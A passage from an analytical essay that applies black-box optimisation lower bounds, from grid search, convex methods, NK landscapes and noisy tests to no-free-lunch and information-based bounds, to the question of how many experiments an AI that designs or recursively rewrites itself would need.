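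This helps surprisingly little when there are many dials. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, shows that guaranteeing a result within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes at least about

$$\left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{n}$$

tests with $n$ dials. To prove this, divide the space into equal cells and suppose that every test returns 0. If the searcher has made fewer tests than there are cells, at least one cell is untested. That cell can contain a peak of height $L/2p$, where $p$ is the number of cells along each dial, without breaking the limit on the slope. The searcher has no way to know which cell it is. Testing the centre of every cell is enough, so a plain grid search is the best method in the worst case.

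*High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example with 11 dials, a slope limit of 2 and a tolerance of 0.01. The grid has 101 points along each dial and about $10^{22}$ in all, and testing every point would take millions of years of computation. Each additional dial multiplies the number of points by 101.

*A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) explains why gradients, which show the direction in which the score rises, don't help in the worst case. If we also limit how fast the slope can change, the exponent falls from $n$ to $n/2$, so 22 dials need roughly as many tests as 11 did before. This improvement comes from the smoother landscape, and a grid search that ignores gradients achieves it too. A hidden peak can still fit between the tests with flat ground around it, so every gradient the searcher receives is zero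 and gives no direction.

More sophisticated methods use the slope limit to skip regions that cannot contain the best design. *LIPO+* (Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues, 2024) proved that a leading family of these methods quickly comes to resemble pure random search as the number of dials increases. With many dials, each test rules out so little of the space that the methods can skip almost nothing.

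The worst case is a nearly flat landscape with one small peak, and many smooth landscapes are much easier. Cesari and Gerchinovitz found that the number of tests needed to find a near-best design of a particular landscape $f$, and to certify that it is near-best, is roughly proportional to

$$\int \frac{dx}{(\max f - f(x) + \varepsilon)^{n}}.$$

Designs with scores close to the maximum contribute most to this integral. On a flat landscape it equals $1/\varepsilon^n$, because the searcher has to check everywhere for a hidden peak. If the score falls steadily in all directions from a single peak, the integral grows only as the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ for a fixed number of dials. So a bounded slope alone gives a very weak guarantee, but it can be useful when few other designs score almost as well as the best.

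### Convex landscapes

Convexity removes the need for exponentially many tests. Loss is a score for which lower is better. It is convex if, along the straight line between any two designs, it never rises above the straight line joining their two losses. For example, a loss shaped like a bowl is convex, but one with many separate dips, like an egg carton, is not.

Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, says convex methods succeed because local information about the loss also gives global information. The gradient describes the loss only near the tested design, but a convex loss never falls below its tangents, so every design on the uphill side is at least as bad as the tested one. A single test can therefore rule out a large part of the space, including designs far from the tested one.

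The centre-of-gravity method uses this fact. The searcher tests the design at the centre of gravity of the remaining region, discards the uphill side and repeats. Each cut removes at least $1/e$ of the volume, or about 37 per cent. With $n$ dials, the method takes on the order of $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$ tests. In the example with 11 dials, where the loss varies by at most 2, reaching a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 128 tests instead of $10^{22}$.

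Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin began the systematic study of such limits in the 1970s (Raginsky and Rakhlin, 2010, *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*). They proved that no method can do better than on the order of $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$ tests when the number of dials, $n$, is fixed and the tolerance, $\varepsilon$, is small.

A model with a billion weights has a billion dials, and even this number of tests is too large for it. Repeatedly stepping in the downhill direction does better. Nesterov's lecture shows that this method reaches a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ in about $(LR/\varepsilon)^2$ tests, where $L$ is the steepest slope and $R$ is the distance from the start to the best design. If $LR$ is 200 times the tolerance, that is 40,000 tests, whether there are a thousand dials or a billion. When there are more dials than tests, no method can guarantee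 an improvement on this by more than a constant factor. The number of dials also matters in *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026), which studies convex losses whose curvature may increase with their slope. Its lower bounds require the number of dials to grow with the number of tests, and with a fixed number of dials the centre-of-gravity method is again much faster.

These figures assume that each test returns a gradient. If it returns only the loss, the searcher can estimate the gradient by moving each dial slightly in turn. With 11 dials, each gradient takes 12 tests, so the 128 steps need about 1,500 tests. More refined methods also need more tests when there are more dials. Nesterov analysed methods that move in random directions and use only the loss. For smooth convex losses with $n$ dials, the fastest version has an error of order $n^2/k^2$ after $k$ steps, compared with $1/k^2$ for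 the best gradient methods, so it takes about $n$ times as many steps to reach the same error.

White-box access can therefore reduce the number of tests an AI developer needs by a factor of about the number of dials. Developers train a model by computing gradients for its billions of weights. They usually can't compute a gradient for a decision such as which documents to include in the training data, so each test returns only a score.

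But a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and training still works. Benning notes that a weaker assumption is enough for fast progress: the slope is never small where the loss is far from its minimum. However, this implies that every flat point is a global optimum, which he considers completely implausible in machine learning. He concludes that theory should study typical landscapes instead of the worst ones, since a randomly selected landscape is unlikely to have a zero gradient at every point tested. The results of such an analysis are only as reliable as its assumptions about which landscapes are typical.

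### Choices that interact

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised a family of landscapes for yes-or-no choices in which one number, $K$, controls how much the choices interact. An NK landscape has $N$ choices, and each contributes an amount that depends on its own setting and the settings of $K$ others. For each choice, a table lists a random contribution for each of the $2^{K+1}$ combinations of these settings. A design's score is the average of its $N$ contributions.

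At $K = 0$, each choice has a best setting that doesn't depend on the others, so the landscape has a single peak. At $K = 39$, with 40 choices, switching any one of them changes all 40 contributions, so the scores of neighbouring designs are unrelated. Such a landscape is extremely rugged, with about 27 billion local optima on average.

We can calculate how many tests are enough to learn an entire NK landscape. If $K = 2$, no interaction involves more than three choices. The searcher can test every design that has at most three features switched on, which takes

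$$1 + 40 + 780 + 9{,}880 = 10{,}701$$

tests. The scores with one feature reveal its separate effect, those with two reveal what the pair adds, and those with three reveal what the triple adds. The searcher can then compute the score of all 1.1 trillion designs and submit the best as test 10,702, although the computation may be very heavy. At $K = 9$, the same method takes about 1.2 billion tests.

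A searcher who knows which choices interact needs far fewer tests. The 40 tables together contain $40\cdot 2^{K+1}$ unknown numbers, and each test gives one equation relating them. The searcher therefore needs at most 320 tests to determine all the scores when $K = 2$, and at most 40,960 when $K = 9$. An AI laboratory could save many experiments by knowing that the learning rate interacts with the batch size but not with the choice of tokeniser, even without knowing whether the interaction is good or bad.

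Some of this testing is unavoidable. Suppose that only one contribution is ever above zero and that it requires $d = K+1$ particular settings at once. The searcher then faces a needle search among the $2^d$ combinations of those settings. Droste and colleagues prove that this takes at least $2^{d-1}+\tfrac12$ tests on average in the worst case. This lower bound is 4.5 tests for three choices, about 524,000 for 20, and about 550 billion for all 40.

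Improvements that never undo one another take far fewer tests to accumulate than improvements that may conflict. Suppose that each choice has one setting that never lowers the score, whatever the others are, and that interactions involve at most $d$ choices. Droste and colleagues give a method that needs on the order of $2^d\log n + n^2$ tests. It finds the settings on which the current score depends, keeps them fixed, and varies the rest at random. With $d = 10$ and 40 choices, the formula gives about 7,000 tests, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1.2 billion for learning every possible interaction.

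### Separable landscapes

A landscape is separable if each choice adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others. Droste and colleagues show that $n+1$ tests are enough for $n$ choices, or 41 for 40 choices. The searcher can test any starting design, then switch each choice once and keep the change if the score rises. After 40 switches, every choice has its best setting. The searcher needs to learn only whether each switch raises the score, not by how much.

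Some sensible methods are slower. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* (Lehre and Witt, 2010) studies searchers that create each new design by randomly changing one earlier design, without favouring any particular choice or setting. Many simple evolutionary methods work like this. On any landscape with a single best design, even a separable one, they need at least on the order of $n\log n$ tests, or about 150 for 40 choices, ignoring constant factors. On a separable landscape, many of their changes undo choices that were already correct.

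A separable landscape also lets a searcher test several changes at once. The score of a design with many changes contains information about all of them, and a searcher can combine several such scores to work out which settings are correct. If each correct setting is worth exactly one point, the minimum number of tests is of order $n/\log n$, fewer than one per choice.

### The information bound

The information bound mentioned earlier is one limit on such cleverness. If any of $|S|$ designs could be the only best one and each test has at most $k$ possible answers, the searcher needs at least $\lceil \log_k |S| \rceil - 1$ tests on average. Droste and colleagues prove this by drawing the searcher's strategy as a tree. There are at most $k^t$ different sequences of answers after $t$ tests, and the tree must be deep enough to include all $|S|$ designs, because the searcher would never test a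 design that was missing from it.

For 40 choices worth one point each, there are 41 possible scores, from 0 to 40, and the bound is 7 tests. Any searcher needs at least that many, but the bound doesn't show whether 7 are enough.

Buzdalov, Doerr and Kever explain in *The Unrestricted Black-Box Complexity of Jump Functions* why the bound is often too low. The bound assumes that all $k$ answers are possible at every test and about equally common. But most random designs have close to 20 correct settings, so a score near 20 provides little information. And after seeing one score, the searcher can predict whether each later score will be odd or even, which rules out about half of the possible answers.

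Their main example also shows how much a searcher can gain by exploiting a known scoring rule. Suppose a design scores 20 if exactly 20 of its 40 settings are correct, 40 if all are correct, and 0 otherwise. Hill climbing fails because no small change to a design that scores 20 leads to a better one. But about one random design in eight scores 20. Starting from such a design, the searcher switches choice 1 together with one other choice. The score stays at 20 if one of the two settings was correct and the other wrong, and drops to 0 if both were correct or both were wrong. Doing this with each of the 39 other choices shows which settings are correct if choice 1 is correct and which are correct if it is wrong, so only two candidates for the best design remain. The whole search takes fewer than 50 tests on average.

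With three possible answers, the information bound for this landscape is 25 tests. Buzdalov and colleagues raise it to 39, so even a perfect searcher needs at least that many, and the method comes close to this bound. Intelligence helps a great deal here, since a searcher that only climbs hills would do little better than chance. But the method depends on knowing exactly how the scores arise.

At the opposite extreme, a single test can reveal which features help. If the first feature adds or subtracts 1 point, the second 2, the third 4 and so on, every combination of good and bad features gives a different total. The searcher can test the design with all 40 features, work out from the score which ones help, and submit the best design as its second test. This works only if the score is accurate to about one part in a trillion, which is far more accurate than scores from real training runs.

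### Noisy tests

Two training runs of the same design usually give somewhat different scores, for example because they start from different random weights. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of these scores, a measure of their typical spread, and let $\Delta$ be the true difference between two designs. If the searcher runs each design $m$ times and compares the averages, the error in the difference is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. This has to be smaller than $\Delta$, so the number of runs must be of order

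$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

No better analysis can avoid this when the noise follows a bell curve and the searcher can only repeat the two runs. If $\Delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the scores of the two designs overlap almost completely, and each run provides evidence proportional to $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$.

Suppose scores vary by 1 percentage point from run to run, and a developer wants a 95 per cent chance of choosing the better of two designs. If the true difference is 1 point, 6 runs of each design are enough. If it is 0.1 points, the developer needs about 540 runs of each.

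Suppose a laboratory finds a series of improvements, the first worth 1 point and each later one worth half as much as the one before. Each halving quadruples the number of runs needed to confirm the improvement. Confirming the tenth, worth about 0.002 points, takes about 2.8 million runs, and all ten together add less than 2 points. Small gains therefore take very many runs to verify unless the laboratory makes its measurements more precise. It can reduce $\sigma$, and with it the number of runs, by using larger benchmarks or by giving both designs the same test questions and the same training data in the same order. But for any given $\sigma$, halving $\Delta$ still quadruples the number of runs.

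Structure also reduces the number of runs needed to overcome noise. Detecting effects of 0.1 points in a separable landscape with 40 choices would take about 22,000 runs if the developer switched one choice at a time. Instead, the developer can vary all 40 at once in a balanced pattern, so that each choice is switched on in half of the runs and varies independently of the others. About 1,080 runs then measure every effect as accurately as that many runs would measure one. With a 5 per cent chance of error for each choice, about two of the 40 settings would still be wrong if all the effects were this small. If the choices interact strongly, the average effects measured this way can be misleading.

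Raginsky and Rakhlin give an example in which noise makes a trivial search long. The loss is $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, where $x$ is the setting of one dial and $\theta$ is its unknown best setting. A test returns the loss and its slope. Without noise, a searcher can find $\theta$ exactly with one test. With noise, the searcher needs on the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ tests to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss. This grows more slowly than $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ because each noisy slope helps to locate $\theta$, and near the minimum a small error in $\theta$ raises the loss very little.

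They also prove a "law of diminishing returns" for a wide class of convex search methods. The landscape becomes flatter near the best design, so the useful part of each answer shrinks while the noise stays the same. An AI that had already found most of the available gains would face this problem even on a bowl-shaped landscape with no false peaks or hidden needles.

Finding out how AI design landscapes are actually shaped requires measurement. The table lists the conditions under which each estimate would apply to them. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are for exact scores, and those for dials use the example with 11 dials, a total range of 2 and a tolerance of 0.01.

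| Assumption | Tests needed | What would make it true of an AI design problem |
|---|---|---|
| The best design could be anywhere, and other scores give no hint of it | About 550 billion for 40 choices | A breakthrough works only when every detail is right, and near misses look like any other failure |
| Any landscape, but a local optimum is enough | Order $\sqrt{n}\cdot 2^{n/2}$, or 6.6 million for 40 choices before constants | Developers accept a design that no single change improves, but the way there may consist of a huge number of tiny gains |
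| One peak and $b$ possible scores | At most about $nb$, or 40,000 for 40 choices and 1,000 scores | Some single change measurably improves every design except the best |
| Bounded slope only | Order $(L/2\varepsilon)^n$, or about $10^{22}$ for 11 dials | Small changes in settings have small effects, and developers know nothing else |
| Convex loss, with gradients | Order $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 128 for 11 dials | A blend of two designs is never worse than the corresponding average of their losses, and developers can compute the slope |
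| Convex loss, without gradients | About $n$ times as many, or 1,500 for 11 dials | The same, but each experiment returns only a score |
| Interactions among at most three choices | At most 10,702 for 40 choices | The effect of each decision depends on only a few others |
| Separable | At most 41 for 40 choices | Each improvement helps by the same amount whatever else the design contains |
| Noisy scores | Order $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ runs to compare two designs | Repeated training runs of one design differ by more than the gain that developers want to detect |

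## What the searcher must already know

The fast methods described so far all use some knowledge of the landscape, for example that it is convex or that its choices do not interact. A much weaker assumption is that the world is simple, meaning that some short rule generates the landscape, though the searcher does not know which one. People who dismiss the no-free-lunch theorems because our universe is orderly often have something like this in mind. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter found that this assumption helps a searcher surprisingly little.

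### Giving simple landscapes more weight

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a string of a million ones, which has a very short description. The record of a million coin tosses would probably need a description about a million bits long. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant. Few objects are simple in this sense, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description at least 11 bits shorter than themselves.

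With 40 yes-or-no choices and scores of 0 or 1, a full table of scores takes 1.1 trillion bits, and almost no landscape has a description much shorter than its table. The universal distribution, which Solomonoff induction uses, favours the few that do. It gives landscape $f$ the probability

$$\mathbf{m}(f) = c\cdot 2^{-K(f)},$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of $f$ for someone who already has the lists of designs and possible scores, and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. We would get roughly the same odds by feeding coin tosses to a computer as a program and seeing which landscape came out. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider this distribution natural for someone who assumes only that some program generated the landscape.

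Under this distribution, searchers no longer tie in average performance. Suppose one needle function has its needle at the design with every feature switched off, and another has it at an irregular mixture of features. The first has a very short description, while describing the second may take about 40 bits just to locate the needle. The two functions have the same histogram but different probabilities, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie. A searcher can therefore gain by testing easily described designs first. Everitt and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently large space, some searchers need fewer tests on average than others to find a best design.

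### Needle functions are simple too

The same paper proves that this advantage is limited. Under the universal distribution, the average number of tests needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of designs. This holds for every searcher, including ideal ones that no computer could run.

This is because needle functions are simple. Describing one takes only a rule, such as "one design scores 1 and the rest score 0", and the needle's position. If the rule takes 20 bits and the position takes 40, the whole description takes 60 bits, compared with about a trillion for a patternless landscape. Each needle function therefore has a probability of at least $2^{-60}$. There are $2^{40}$ of them, so together they have a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Adding another two-way choice to the design makes each needle function half as likely but doubles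 their number, so this total does not shrink as the space grows.

Every searcher needs about 550 billion tests on average when the needle could be anywhere. Even if it needed no tests on other landscapes, its overall average would be at least a millionth of that, or about 524,000 tests. Each choice beyond 40 would double this figure. But a searcher could have this average and still succeed almost immediately on all but one landscape in a million, because a few very slow searches can dominate an average.

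My figure of 20 bits is only for illustration, and the true constant may be far smaller.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a version for searchers that a computer can run. A short program can simulate such a searcher on every possible landscape and output one on which it finds the best design last. This worst landscape is only slightly more complex than the searcher's program, so the universal distribution gives it a fixed share of the probability. If the searcher's program is 100 bits long, that share is around $2^{-100}$, and Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating the result. With $2^{40}$ designs, the guaranteed minimum would be far below one test. It would exceed one test only with about $2^{100}$ designs or more.

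Some simple landscapes other than needles also defeat a sensible searcher. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, describes how to make one from any easy landscape by swapping the scores of the best and worst designs. The new landscape takes only slightly longer to describe, but its best design now sits among the worst ones, where a method that follows high scores will not search. McDermott doubts that such contrived landscapes arise often in practice, which is reasonable but assumes more than that the world is simple.

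### Prediction is easier to justify than optimisation

A predictor that gives every design in a needle function a score of 0 is wrong about only one design in 1.1 trillion, yet it is useless for finding the needle. Simplicity is therefore a better reason to expect accurate prediction than to expect successful optimisation.

The case for prediction is strong. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) showed that trained networks can compress the labels of real datasets far below the length that random labels would need. Neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. Networks built for images learned to predict ad clicks and airline delays, and even untrained language models were biased toward simple number sequences. Wolpert replies that arguments from short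 programs assume a particular distribution over problems, which is consistent with his theorems. He is right, but few people would reject that assumption for prediction.

Even a good predictor needs suitable data. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen four-digit binary strings, each labelled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably adopt the simplest rule that fits, which is "the label is always 0", and get the other eight wrong. It would probably learn the right rule from randomly chosen examples. A searcher that keeps testing variants of its best design so far collects similarly one-sided data, and may learn little about much better designs that are very different from those it has tested.

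Yudkowsky's coin examples, in his reply to Chollet, are also about prediction. They show why an orderly universe makes learning possible, but not that a learner could find a better AI design in few tests. That would require a more specific kind of order in the landscape. One candidate is locality, McDermott's term for the condition that neighbouring designs differ less in score, on average, than two designs picked at random. Needle functions fail this condition because a pair of neighbours is as likely to include the needle as any other pair. The trap in the previous section, where the score counts features except at one secret design, meets the condition, so locality can lead a searcher to good designs without leading it to the best one.

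### Measuring knowledge in bits

*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) proves two bounds on how well a searcher can do with a given amount of information. The searcher looks for any member of a target set $T$, which contains $k$ of the $|\Omega|$ designs in the space $\Omega$. A random test succeeds with probability $p = k/|\Omega|$. The information resource $F$ is everything the searcher can consult, including initial data and the answers to tests. The searcher's success rate $q$ is the probability that a test hits the target, averaged over all its tests.

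The first bound is that a searcher can reach a success rate of $q$ or more on at most a share

$$\frac{p}{q}$$

of all problems, where a problem is any pairing of a target set with an information resource. With one target among $2^{40}$ designs, a searcher can reach a rate of one half on at most one problem in 550 billion. To see why, fix the information resource. The searcher's average probabilities of testing each design add up to 1, so at most two designs can have a probability of one half or more. The searcher reaches the required rate only if the target is one of those two. In general, a searcher can beat chance by a factor of $2^b$ on at most a share $2^{-b}$ of problems.

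The second bound applies to the problems that actually arise, with whatever probabilities they have:

$$q \le \frac{I(T;F) + D + 1}{I_\Omega}.$$

Here $q$ is also an average over those problems, and the other quantities are in bits:

- $I_\Omega = \log_2(|\Omega|/k)$ measures how rare the targets are. It is 40 for one target among $2^{40}$ designs.
- $I(T;F)$, the mutual information, is how much the information resource reveals about the target on average.
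- $D$ measures how far the odds on the target depart from uniform before the searcher consults $F$. It is 0 if every target is equally likely, and 40 if the target is certain.
- The 1 is the most that luck can contribute.

For a success rate of one half, the bound gives $I(T;F) + D \ge 40\cdot\tfrac12 - 1 = 19$, so the searcher needs at least 19 bits from feedback and prior knowledge together.

The proof compares two measures of the remaining uncertainty about the target. Locating the target with no information takes 40 bits. The prior odds reduce this by $D$ and the resource by $I(T;F)$, leaving $40 - D - I(T;F)$ bits. Suppose instead that we know only which design the searcher picked, and that it is right with probability $q$. We can specify the target by stating whether the pick is right, which takes at most 1 bit on average, and, if it is wrong, giving the target's position, which takes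 at most 40 bits. The average total is therefore at most $1 + 40(1-q)$ bits. The pick cannot contain more information about the target than the resource used to make it, so $40 - D - I(T;F)$ is no greater than $1 + 40(1-q)$. Rearranging gives the bound.

Having enough bits does not guarantee success. If a source reveals the whole target half the time and nothing otherwise, it provides 20 bits on average, and the searcher succeeds about half the time. A source that always reveals 20 of the 40 correct settings also provides 20 bits, but it leaves about a million designs, so a single test succeeds only about once in a million. *Limits of Transfer Learning* (Williams, Tadesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to knowledge carried over from an earlier problem and found a similar gap. In a grid of 256 cells with one target, learning which half contains the target raises the success rate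 of a single guess from 1/256 to 1/128. The bound on that rate rises from 1/8 to 1/4, which is 32 times the actual rate in both cases.

The bound also does not account for how hard it is to extract the information. If $F$ is the complete table of a needle function, it contains all 40 bits identifying the target, so the bound permits certain success. But a searcher that can only run tests gets about $4\times10^{-11}$ bits on average from its first test. On a separable landscape, a test that settles one choice provides a full bit. Knowing that a landscape is separable lets the searcher learn much more from each test, although it does not make any design more likely to be the best.

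Knowledge also has to be correct. In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) define a searcher's bias towards a target as its average success rate minus that of random testing. They prove that a searcher without bias does no better than chance, and that any searcher's biases towards all possible targets of a given size add up to zero. For example, suppose a searcher tests one of three designs, picking X 80 per cent of the time and Y and Z 10 per cent each. Its bias is about +0.47 towards X and about −0.23 towards each of Y and Z, so it does worse than chance if Y or Z is the target.

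### Where the bits could come from

An AI that designs AI would start with some knowledge. If published research had settled 30 of the 40 choices correctly, 1,024 designs would remain, and even a needle search among them would take only about 512 tests on average. Mathematical theory can help without any tests. If a proof showed that ten choices cannot affect the score, 1,024 designs would share the top score, and $I_\Omega$ would fall from 40 to 30 bits. A modest goal also lowers the requirement. If one design in a million is good enough, $I_\Omega$ is about 20 bits, and reaching a success rate of one half takes at least 9 bits.

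Language models are trained on much of the published research, but this alone does not make them good at forecasting which ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could choose the better of two research ideas. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers. Training on the task helps. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), smaller models trained to make these comparisons matched or beat leading general-purpose ones. The experiments covered only language processing and did not establish how much such forecasts would speed up research. Forecasts also contain less information than their accuracy may suggest. When both ideas are equally likely to win, a forecaster who is right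 75 per cent of the time provides about 0.19 bits per comparison.

A searcher can also get this knowledge from earlier experiments. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine research settings, which had taken 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They asked a language model to predict how much untested changes would help, then compared its ranking with the measured results using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

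Across five settings, the average correlation between the model's predictions and the results was 0.506 when the model relied on its own knowledge and 0.774 when it also had records from the same setting. If predictions and results were jointly normal, these correlations would correspond to about 0.2 and 0.7 bits of information per candidate. In a separate comparison of five pretraining settings, records from other settings raised the average correlation from 0.628 to 0.729. In a search limited to 24 experiments, the best improvement found was 15.8 per cent larger with records from the same setting and 11.6 per cent larger with records from other settings.

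More reasoning helped much less than this information did. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest level increased it to 0.892. Among 13 language models, the weakest model with records ranked changes better than the strongest model without them. These results fit the theory well, though they cover only particular models and changes broadly similar to those in the records.

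Wang and colleagues also give an example of misleading knowledge. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser, a training algorithm, would improve a small model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly without any records, presumably because it could account for the existing recipe.

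A searcher can get prior knowledge from one method and good use of feedback from another. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares ways of tuning the training settings of a small language model. Within a fixed set of options, standard search algorithms beat language-model agents, which had trouble keeping track of earlier trials, but the algorithms lacked the language models' knowledge of the field. Centaur, a hybrid of the two, did best, even with a language model of 0.8 billion parameters.

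Much of this prior knowledge comes from earlier tests, which the next searcher doesn't have to repeat. But an AI that goes beyond what those tests covered needs new theory or new experiments.

### The few problems that arise

Montañez's first bound counts every conceivable pairing of a target with an information resource, including pairings where the feedback has nothing to do with the target. McDermott objects to no-free-lunch results because the problems people want to solve are a tiny and unusual part of all conceivable ones, and the same objection applies here. Montañez anticipated it, arguing that favourable problems are a small share of the total whatever their real probabilities. In answer to McDermott, Montañez and colleagues add that their results count the problems on which a search succeeds instead of averaging performance, and so also cover sets that are not closed under permutation.

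Neither reply answers the objection. A one-in-550-billion share of conceivable problems could still include every problem that engineers face. The first bound therefore shows that a searcher must be well matched to its problems, but not that such matches are rare in practice. The objection does not affect the second bound, which uses the real probabilities. If good matches are common, the bits must come from the prior odds or the feedback, and we can ask what supplies them.

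McDermott's own explanation is that general-purpose search methods already suit the problems people care about, because researchers have kept the methods that worked and dropped the rest. He also argues that living things could not have evolved in a world without exploitable structure, so our existence is evidence that the world has some. This supports trusting learning from experience in general, but our existence is weak evidence about the shape of the landscape of AI designs, because evolution did not depend on it. McDermott cautions that even when a method works on some problems, the claim that it will work on others needs support.

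## Whether a searcher that rewrites itself escapes the bounds

The lower bounds hold for a searcher's whole run, including any rewrites of its own code. They therefore still limit an AI that redesigns itself, even if a later version suits the landscape better than the first or searches in a way that no human has thought of.

### One rule from the first test to the last

Suppose version 1 of a searcher tests a design, receives a score and replaces its own code with version 2, which chooses the next design. Version 2's code depends only on version 1's code, the score and any random choices, so the second test does too. Every later test likewise depends only on version 1's code, the scores so far and any random choices. A single fixed rule therefore describes the whole process: start with version 1, make every rewrite that the scores so far lead to, and run the test that the resulting version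 chooses.

This rule turns past answers into the next test, which is all that Droste and colleagues require of a searcher. Call it $R$. Query complexity is the smallest value over all searchers, and $R$ is one of them, so

$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\,[T(R,f)]\ \ge\ \inf_{A}\ \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[T(A,f)].$$

A searcher that rewrites itself after each test therefore still needs about 550 billion tests on average to find the one target design among 1.1 trillion.

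The earlier example with three designs shows how little the rewriting adds. The adaptive searcher tests Y, then Z if Y scored 1 or X if Y scored 0. A programmer could write it as a program that tests Y and then overwrites itself with either "test Z" or "test X". An ordinary program with an if-statement would run exactly the same tests.

Denis (2008) made a similar point on the SL4 mailing list, in a thread called *A model of RSI* (recursive self-improvement). He argued that there is no substantial difference between a program and its data, so self-rewriting is an illusion. The programmer Matt Mahoney, who had just posted a formal definition of RSI, conceded that it did not distinguish a self-rewriting program from a simple program with a goal. Montañez's definition of search can also accommodate rewriting, since it lets the algorithm update its internal state after every test.

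A self-improving AI must also decide which rewrites to keep. It can do this by reasoning or by practising on simulated problems, which uses only computation and no tests, but teaches it nothing new about the real landscape. It can also try each rewrite on the real landscape and see how well it does, but those trials are tests and count towards the bound. The minimum number of tests therefore already includes any that the AI uses to learn how to search.

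### What the argument leaves open

The bound sets a minimum for the total number of tests but doesn't limit the pace of progress within a run. In the compatibility problem described earlier, the searcher runs 780 tests on pairs of features, none of which scores more than 2, and then finds the best design with test 781. A self-improving AI could likewise make little visible progress for a long time and then improve very quickly.

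*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sketches an argument that would rule out self-improvement altogether. If a program can turn itself into one that solves a problem, it could already solve that problem, because the rewriting was part of its method. This is true if "can solve" means "would solve eventually". But people who expect an intelligence explosion care about how quickly a machine solves problems, and a later version may be much quicker than the first.

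The first version may also be far from optimal. On a separable landscape with 40 choices, random testing takes about 550 billion tests on average, while switching one choice at a time takes at most 41. Suppose an AI began with random testing, realised after 1,000 tests that the choices don't interact, and rewrote itself to use the second method. It would finish within 1,041 tests, about 500 million times sooner than by random testing alone. But it could make such a gain only once, because any further rewrite could save at most 40 tests. Nobody knows how much today's AI researchers could gain in this way, because nobody has calculated the query complexity of AI design.

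Tests may get faster as the AI improves. If the first test takes an hour and each test leads to an improvement that shortens the next by 1 per cent, then all the tests together take less than 100 hours, however many there are. But test 5,000 would have to finish in less than a billionth of a billionth of a second, so the speedups would have to stop long before that.

Black-box bounds also don't apply to an AI that can read its own code. Like a programmer, it could find a bug that discards half the training data by reading the training script, without running a series of experiments. It could also compute gradients for its own weights. This access helps only if the AI can work out from the code what a change would do. For most changes to a large model, researchers still have to train the model to find out.

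Finally, lessons from one problem can help with the next. Suppose an AI faces 1,000 needle searches one after another and knows that the needles all have the same settings for the first 30 of their 40 choices. The first search takes about 550 billion tests. Each later one takes about 512, because only ten settings remain unknown, so the average over all 1,000 searches is about 550 million. A lower bound still applies to the whole sequence, but it is much lower than 1,000 times the bound for a single search. An AI that keeps redesigning itself also faces a sequence of related problems, so a bound for one redesign could greatly overstate how many tests the next one needs.

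### Programs that propose better programs

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models designs that are themselves searchers. Each program in a finite set proposes other programs with fixed probabilities. The system runs its current program to get a proposal and switches to the proposed program if that one has a lower score. A program's score is the average number of steps the system needs to reach the best program from there, given that later switches follow the same scores.

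Wang illustrates the model with four programs, of which $p_1$ is the best.

| Current program | Chance of proposing $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$, $p_4$ | Average steps to reach $p_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 |
| $p_2$ | 0.75, 0, 0.25, 0 | 4/3 |
| $p_3$ | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 8/3 |
| $p_4$ | 0, 0.58, 0, 0.42 | about 3.06 |

The calculation starts from the best program and works backwards. At first only $p_1$ has a score, so the system would accept no other proposal. From $p_2$ it would get $p_1$ with probability 3/4 at each step, so reaching $p_1$ would take 4/3 steps on average. From $p_3$ it would take 4 steps on average, and from $p_4$ it would never reach $p_1$. The lowest of these figures is final, so $p_2$ scores 4/3.

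Now the system can also accept $p_2$ as a stepping stone. From $p_3$, each step leads to $p_1$ a quarter of the time, to $p_2$ a quarter of the time and nowhere useful otherwise. The average $E$ therefore satisfies

$$E = 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 0 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac43 + \tfrac12 E,$$

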